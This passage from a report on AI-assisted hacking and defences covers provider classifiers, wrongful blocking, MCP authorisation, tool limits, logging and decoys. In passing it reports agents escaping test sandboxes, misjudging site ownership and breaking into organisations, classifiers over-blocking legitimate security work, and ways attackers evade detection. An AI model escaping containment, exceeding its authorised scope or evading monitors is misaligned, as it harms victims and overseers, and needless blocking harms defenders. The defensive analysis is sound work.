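One such request raises the probability that an account belongs to an attacker to only 0.2%, but ten raise it to about 51%. If the attacker spreads the ten requests evenly over five accounts, each account reaches only 0.4%. No number of requests can distinguish an attacker from a penetration tester who sends them equally often, because each request then multiplies the odds by 1 instead of 2.

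In one version of this approach, described in Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), the company summarises what a whole organisation is doing with the model. This helps it tell dual-use work from malicious work, especially in large automated operations. For example, a summary might show that a customer who claims to test one client's network is working on thirty unrelated networks.

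Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic is developing signals to detect the kind of operation GTG-1002 ran. These include long sequences of actions without human involvement, decisions by the model to change course during an attack, and the use of tools through MCP servers. An agent repairing a website may do all of these things, so none is suspicious by itself. They become informative when combined with other evidence, such as security programs running against many unrelated companies. Guru and colleagues give no detection rates for these signals.

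These measures require the provider to store what customers send. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, overriding earlier agreements to keep nothing. Its verification programme also requires retention, though some organisations are exempt. A hospital or bank may have good reasons to keep its security work off someone else's servers. Anthropic is preparing an option that would let eligible customers store the data on cloud systems they control.

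### Bans and shared intelligence

When investigators are confident that an account belongs to an attacker, the provider can close it and warn others. Anthropic disrupted the activity in the cases it described in September, used the findings to improve its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared information with authorities and other companies. Google's threat analysts say the company also disables accounts and passes what it learns to the teams that train Gemini and its classifiers.

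The harm may already have happened by the time a provider bans an attacker. The attacker can then open another account, steal one or move to a competitor. Sharing information between providers makes moving to a competitor harder, provided the competitor also runs the model on its own servers and monitors how people use it. Even a late discovery can help victims, because many don't know that anyone has broken in.

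Fable and Mythos do not appear in Anthropic's September hacking cases, which is encouraging, and the classifiers are probably part of the reason. But both models were new and more expensive than the alternatives, and the attackers were getting good enough results with weaker ones. An attack that looked like authorised testing might also have gone undetected.

### What wrongful blocking costs defenders

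Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are harmless, a practice it calls a safety margin. Because a request has to look clearly safe to get through, a slightly disguised attack is more likely to be blocked. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifier it added after the Amazon report stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted ordinary coding and debugging more often.

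When attackers are rare, even a very accurate filter blocks mostly legitimate requests. Imagine 100,000 security requests, of which 100 come from attackers. A classifier that catches 99% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop 99 malicious requests and 999 legitimate ones, so about 91% of its blocks would be mistakes. Cutting the rate of wrongful blocks by 60% would reduce them to about 400, but they would still make up about 80% of all blocks.

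Real-world rates are harder to find. According to Forrester, Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 switched to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US took this for a false-positive rate and found that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards much more often. Routine terms such as "CVE", the label for a publicly catalogued flaw, often caused the switch. The two results are compatible because Anthropic's figure covers all users, including those whose requests have nothing to do with security, and presumably counts some correct switches.

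The newest figures, from Pogorelec (2026), *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, show that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity. A fall in blocks could mean that more attacks get through. But Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, and if attackers are a small share of users, most of the fall must have come from legitimate requests. Verification hasn't eliminated mistaken blocks either, since Anthropic warns approved users that they may still be blocked from work their tier allows.

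Safeguards can also block research. Those on OpenAI's API prevented Singer and colleagues from testing some OpenAI models with Incalmo. Providers can switch off their own filters for testing, but independent researchers need permission. Without it, public evidence about what these models can do will come disproportionately from the companies that sell them.

The benefit of safeguards is harder to measure than the harm to defenders, because blocked defenders can complain but nobody can count the break-ins that didn't happen. Anthropic calls making safeguards both strong and precise enough "a major challenge". Verified access looks like the most promising way to reduce the conflict between stopping attackers and helping defenders, because it gives the provider information that isn't in the request. It works less well for a small company with no security team, or for a volunteer who maintains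 free software and has never had to prove that role to anyone.

### Models anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model, so users can run it on rented or private machines with no account, classifier or usage records. The only safeguard that comes with the model is its training to refuse requests, which users can weaken with further training. They may not need to, since Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks even with its safeguards intact.

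If an open model can do the same job, blocking a request delays and inconveniences an attacker but doesn't deny him the capability. Anthropic applies this reasoning to vulnerability finding. It aims to block Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, and to let it find the rest so that defenders can fix them. As open models improve, this rule will justify blocking fewer searches.

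Safeguards on closed models are still worth having while open models lag behind, and probably afterwards. Many of the attackers in the published cases used Claude even though they could have downloaded an open model, presumably because Claude was better or easier to use. Running a very large open model takes expensive hardware, and companies that host such models can monitor their customers, although an attacker can look for a host that doesn't. An attacker can also use both kinds of model, as the one in Unit 42's case did, and give the closed ones only tasks that look harmless.

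## What can be built into tools, protocols and the systems under attack?

A safeguard built into a connector restricts only the people who use that connector unmodified. Anyone who can program can remove the safeguard, write another connector or give the model a plain terminal. A safeguard on the target system, such as a login that requires a second factor, applies to every attacker, including those who use an open model or no model.

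Connector safeguards are still useful, because an agent can do damage even when its user means no harm, as the test incidents of 2026 showed. They can also stop casual misuse, such as by an employee who points the company's agent at a rival's website and wouldn't know how to build an agent of their own. They do little against a determined attacker like GTG-1002, which built its own harness.

The ratings below are based on how each measure works, not on trials. "Partly" means a measure limits, slows or exposes the activity but may not stop it.

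| Measure | Who controls it | Honest user's errant agent | Casual misuser | Determined attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools | Connector's developer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limited credentials | Owner of the service they open | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Human approval | User and maker of the application | Yes | No | No |
| Network restrictions on the agent | Organisation running the agent | Yes | Yes | No |
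| Logs of tool calls | Organisation running the agent | Partly | Partly | No |
| Signed web requests (proposed) | Agent's operator and the website | Partly | Partly | No |
| Prompt patching | Target | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Strong authentication | Target | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Rate limits | Target | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Decoys and monitoring | Target | Partly | Partly | Partly |

### Narrow tools

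A narrow tool performs one operation with fixed inputs, such as looking up an order by its number, so a mistaken or hijacked agent can do less damage with it than with a terminal.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies including the UK's NCSC and the US National Security Agency, gives the example of a company that lets an agent for installing software updates write almost anywhere on its devices. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. If its only tool had been one for installing approved updates, it could not have deleted the logs.

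Narrow tools give little protection if a broad one is still available. In the government institutes' joint exercise, agents that lost one tool used the remaining one to start the same program. The agencies recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and regularly checking that these are still secure.

MCP also lets a server label its tools, for example as read-only or destructive, so that an application can ask for confirmation before a risky call. Model Context Protocol (2026) calls these labels hints, because a dishonest server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. An application should assume that an unlabelled tool is destructive, but applications vary in how strictly they do so. GitHub offers a read-only mode for its connector, which about 17% of users have turned on.

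A label on one tool can't show what that tool makes possible when combined with others. A tool that searches email is much riskier in a session that also has a tool for sending data out. The protocol's maintainers therefore advise anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox.

### Authorisation in MCP

In Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the current specification, authorisation is optional, as it was in the Model Context Protocol version of November 2025. When a remote server does require it, the process works roughly like this:

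1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and names the permissions the operation needs, such as reading files.
2. The client opens a browser window, where the user approves those permissions.
3. A separate authorisation server issues an access token that is valid only for that MCP server.
4. The client attaches the token to every request, and the server checks it each time.

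If the agent later needs to write files as well, the server rejects the request again and specifies the extra permission required. The client then requests a new token that covers both the old and new permissions.

Combining them saves the user from approving the same thing repeatedly, but an agent can then finish a long task with more access than any single step required. The six agencies instead recommend withdrawing extra rights as soon as the subtask that needed them is over. An organisation can get some of the convenience and some of the protection by issuing short-lived tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends them because a thief's requests look legitimate to the server for as long as the stolen token works. The same rules forbid a server from passing a client's token on to another service, which helps prevent a thief from using one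 stolen token to reach several systems.

These rules apply to remote servers. A server on the user's computer takes its credentials from that computer's settings, so an agent on a programmer's laptop may start with any powerful keys the programmer has stored there.

Authorisation also protects only the service behind the MCP server. It can stop an agent from reading a company's files without permission, but it doesn't stop the agent's user from attacking somebody else. GTG-1002 ran its hacking programs through MCP servers on machines it controlled, so it had no reason to make those servers require a token.

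Standards for the identity of agents are at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), outlines a project to adapt existing systems for managing identity and access. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the draft as a set of questions for industry and government about how to identify and control agents that act with little supervision. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November talk by Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the draft.

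The six agencies already recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys. When several agents share a key, anyone who steals it can act as any of them, and investigators may not be able to tell from the logs which agent did what.

### Approval, network limits and logs

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but it leaves the design of that step to each application. The July version made one kind of approval easier. A server can now respond to a call by asking the user for confirmation, and it carries out the operation only when the client repeats the call with the user's answer attached. The database company Supabase said its tools could use this before running a query that deletes data.

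People can't carefully approve everything a busy agent does. During Anthropic's PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took about 1,400 actions before it published its package. Approving them at ten seconds each would have taken almost four hours, and few people would still be reading closely by the end. If only 2% of the actions had needed approval, the 28 decisions would have taken less than five minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports the NCSC's concern that agents can act faster than people can review their actions.

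The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They suggest requiring approval for system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting important records, but none of this constrains a malicious user.

Network restrictions work without anyone having to watch the agent. An organisation can put an agent on a machine that can reach only a few named systems, so a request to any other address fails, however the model classifies that address. But the restriction has to be sound, as OpenAI learned when its test agents escaped. A harness can also check each proposed action against the scope the organisation has authorised and block anything outside it.

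Logs help staff find out what an agent did, provided the agent can't alter them. The agencies advise running agents in environments where they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. They also admit that agents produce long, repetitive logs where important events are hard to find.

The July version of MCP deprecates the protocol's logging feature. The feature will keep working for at least another year, but new products need to keep their records some other way. One option is a gateway, a program that sits between an organisation's agents and the servers they use. Requests to remote servers now carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can allow, refuse or count calls without reading their contents. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* describes a gateway with lists of permitted and forbidden tools, approval steps and a limit on how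 often each agent can make calls. This gateway also scans results for leaked passwords and hidden instructions. A company can require its own agents to go through a gateway, but not an intruder's.

### An agent that tests one company's website

Suppose an online bookshop wants an agent to look for faults in its website every night. The bookshop makes a copy of the site with invented customers and orders, and puts the agent on a machine that can reach only the copy. The agent gets tools to open a page, fill in a form, run a few standard checks and file a report, but no terminal. It logs in with a test account whose password expires each morning, and it must wait for a member of staff before running any check that might crash the site.

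One night the agent reaches the checkout page, which links to the website of the company that handles card payments. The agent tries to open the payment page to test it too, but the request fails because the machine has no connection to that address. The log records the attempt, and the staff see it in the morning. The agent doesn't have to work out who owns the payment site, a kind of judgment that several agents in the 2026 incidents got wrong.

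Under this arrangement, the agent can't find faults in how the shop passes customers to the payment company, so someone has to test that separately, with the payment company's agreement. Without a terminal, the agent also can't write its own programs.

Suppose an employee wants to use the agent against a competing bookshop. He changes the address in its instructions, and the request fails for the same reason as before. If he knows enough to run a model with his own tools at home, none of the shop's precautions apply. The remaining obstacles are the competitor's own defences and, if the model has a provider, the provider's refusals and classifiers.

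### Patching and passwords

A patch stops anyone from exploiting a known flaw, however they found it. In May 2026 the NCSC warned organisations to expect a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI helps software makers find more flaws in their products. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that the agency wants security teams to patch internet-facing devices first, then work inwards. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* describes the agency's general policy as "update by default", with exceptions for safety-critical systems.

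Organisations may have less time to prepare than they are used to. According to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, the Australian Signals Directorate noted that researchers had used cheap open-weight models to reproduce many of the discoveries made with Claude Mythos. The agency no longer thinks it is safe to assume that hostile groups will be many months behind the best models.

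Patching can't fix a weak password or a flaw that nobody has reported. The NCSC also wants software makers to adopt designs that prevent whole classes of flaws, such as errors in how programs handle memory, and wants organisations to get better at spotting intruders. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) similarly calls effective security controls the best defence and advises organisations to review how they detect and contain malicious activity.

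In the FortiGate attacks, requiring a second factor would have kept attackers from logging in with only a guessed password. A second factor gives less protection against stolen login tokens, which ShinyHunters affiliates collected in bulk, because a token shows that the user has already logged in. Shorter token lifetimes help by limiting how long a stolen token works.

### Rate limits and decoys

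Rate limits take away some of an agent's advantage in speed. If a website allows five wrong passwords per account every 15 minutes, an attacker gets 480 guesses a day at each account, compared with 86,400 for a program that guesses once a second without a limit. The limit does much less against an attacker who tries the same common password on thousands of accounts. The site also needs to watch the total number of failures across all accounts, and even then an attacker can spread the attempts over many IP addresses.

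A decoy is a machine, account or file that exists only to attract intruders. Employees have no reason to use it, so any contact with it is suspicious. Suppose a network has 40 real machines and 4 decoys, and an intruder who can't tell them apart tries 10 of the 44 at random. The probability of touching at least one decoy is

1 − (34/44 × 33/43 × 32/42 × 31/41) ≈ 66%

An agent that surveys every machine is certain to touch a decoy, and this thoroughness is part of what makes agents effective at reconnaissance. The calculation is only an illustration, since the real figure depends on how convincing the decoys are. An agent that recognises them can avoid them.

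An attacker's risk of detection adds up over a long attack, but decoys and monitoring are useful only if the defender responds effectively. The small defensive model alias2-mini failed to do this.

### Should agents have to identify themselves?

Websites usually recognise automated visitors by their network address or by the name a program sends, which anyone can copy. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a more reliable method. An agent's operator publishes a cryptographic key at a web address, and the agent signs each request with the matching private key. The website fetches the published key to check the signature. It can then recognise the same agent on later visits and admit, limit or block it.

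A valid signature shows that the owner of the published key signed the request. It doesn't show that the agent is harmless or has permission to do what it is doing, and the agent's operator can drop one web address and start again with another. Meunier and Major, who work for Cloudflare and Google, say the method is for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. A website could refuse all unsigned automated traffic, but an attacker can make an automated browser look like an ordinary visitor's.

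The proposal would be more useful when an honest organisation's agent does harm the organisation did not intend. At least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed. With signed requests, a website that found strange activity in its records would have an address to trace, and it could block that agent without blocking everyone who uses the same cloud service. This would work only if the agent used a browser or program that signs its requests, and an agent with a terminal can easily avoid doing so.

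The proposal is still a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a different scheme that would let websites admit the bots they want, and limit them, without linking a request to a particular sender. This would better protect the privacy of people who use agents, but it would make a stray agent harder to trace.

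### Using agents to find faults first

An organisation can also use the attacker's tools to test its own systems. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week project in which the institute used several models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its research platform. The copy held no real data but had the same faults and defences as the live version. AISI assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other researchers' data.

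The staff tried three methods. In one, a coding agent read the platform's source code and reported possible flaws. In another, an autonomous agent explored the running system. In the third, a security researcher directed a coding agent and approved each action before it ran.

Reading the source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were minor or impossible to exploit. This method was the easiest to start but took the most staff time, because only experienced engineers could sort the results. Both of the other methods uncovered a mistake in how the platform separated its users. By combining five steps, an ordinary user could reach other people's work and data without those people doing anything. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the mistake.

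One model found this route for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. Neither figure includes staff. One engineer at an assumed £500 a day would cost £5,000 over ten working days, more than five times the bill for the models. An attacker would also have to pay skilled people or trust the agent's reports, but needs only one working route, while the defender has to sort through every report. The defender's advantages include the source code, permission to test and the ability to fix what the agent finds. All five steps were necessary, so fixing any one of them would have closed this route.

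The project also measured how well two monitoring systems detected the autonomous agent. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of its activity as a security event. A more advanced system, with sensors on the machines and scans of the cloud environment, flagged some of the more aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials. Both systems were monitoring the same platform, so this is good evidence that the choice of monitoring matters, at least there. AISI doesn't say how quickly the alerts came, so it isn't clear whether staff would have had time to stop a real intruder.

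The models had different strengths, but each found something worth fixing, so a defender can benefit without the most restricted model. A small organisation may still struggle to use the results. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* reports the NCSC's advice that such searches work only when an organisation can check the findings, decide which are urgent and fix the underlying causes. The agency also advises organisations to consider their legal and contractual duties before sending source code to an outside AI company.
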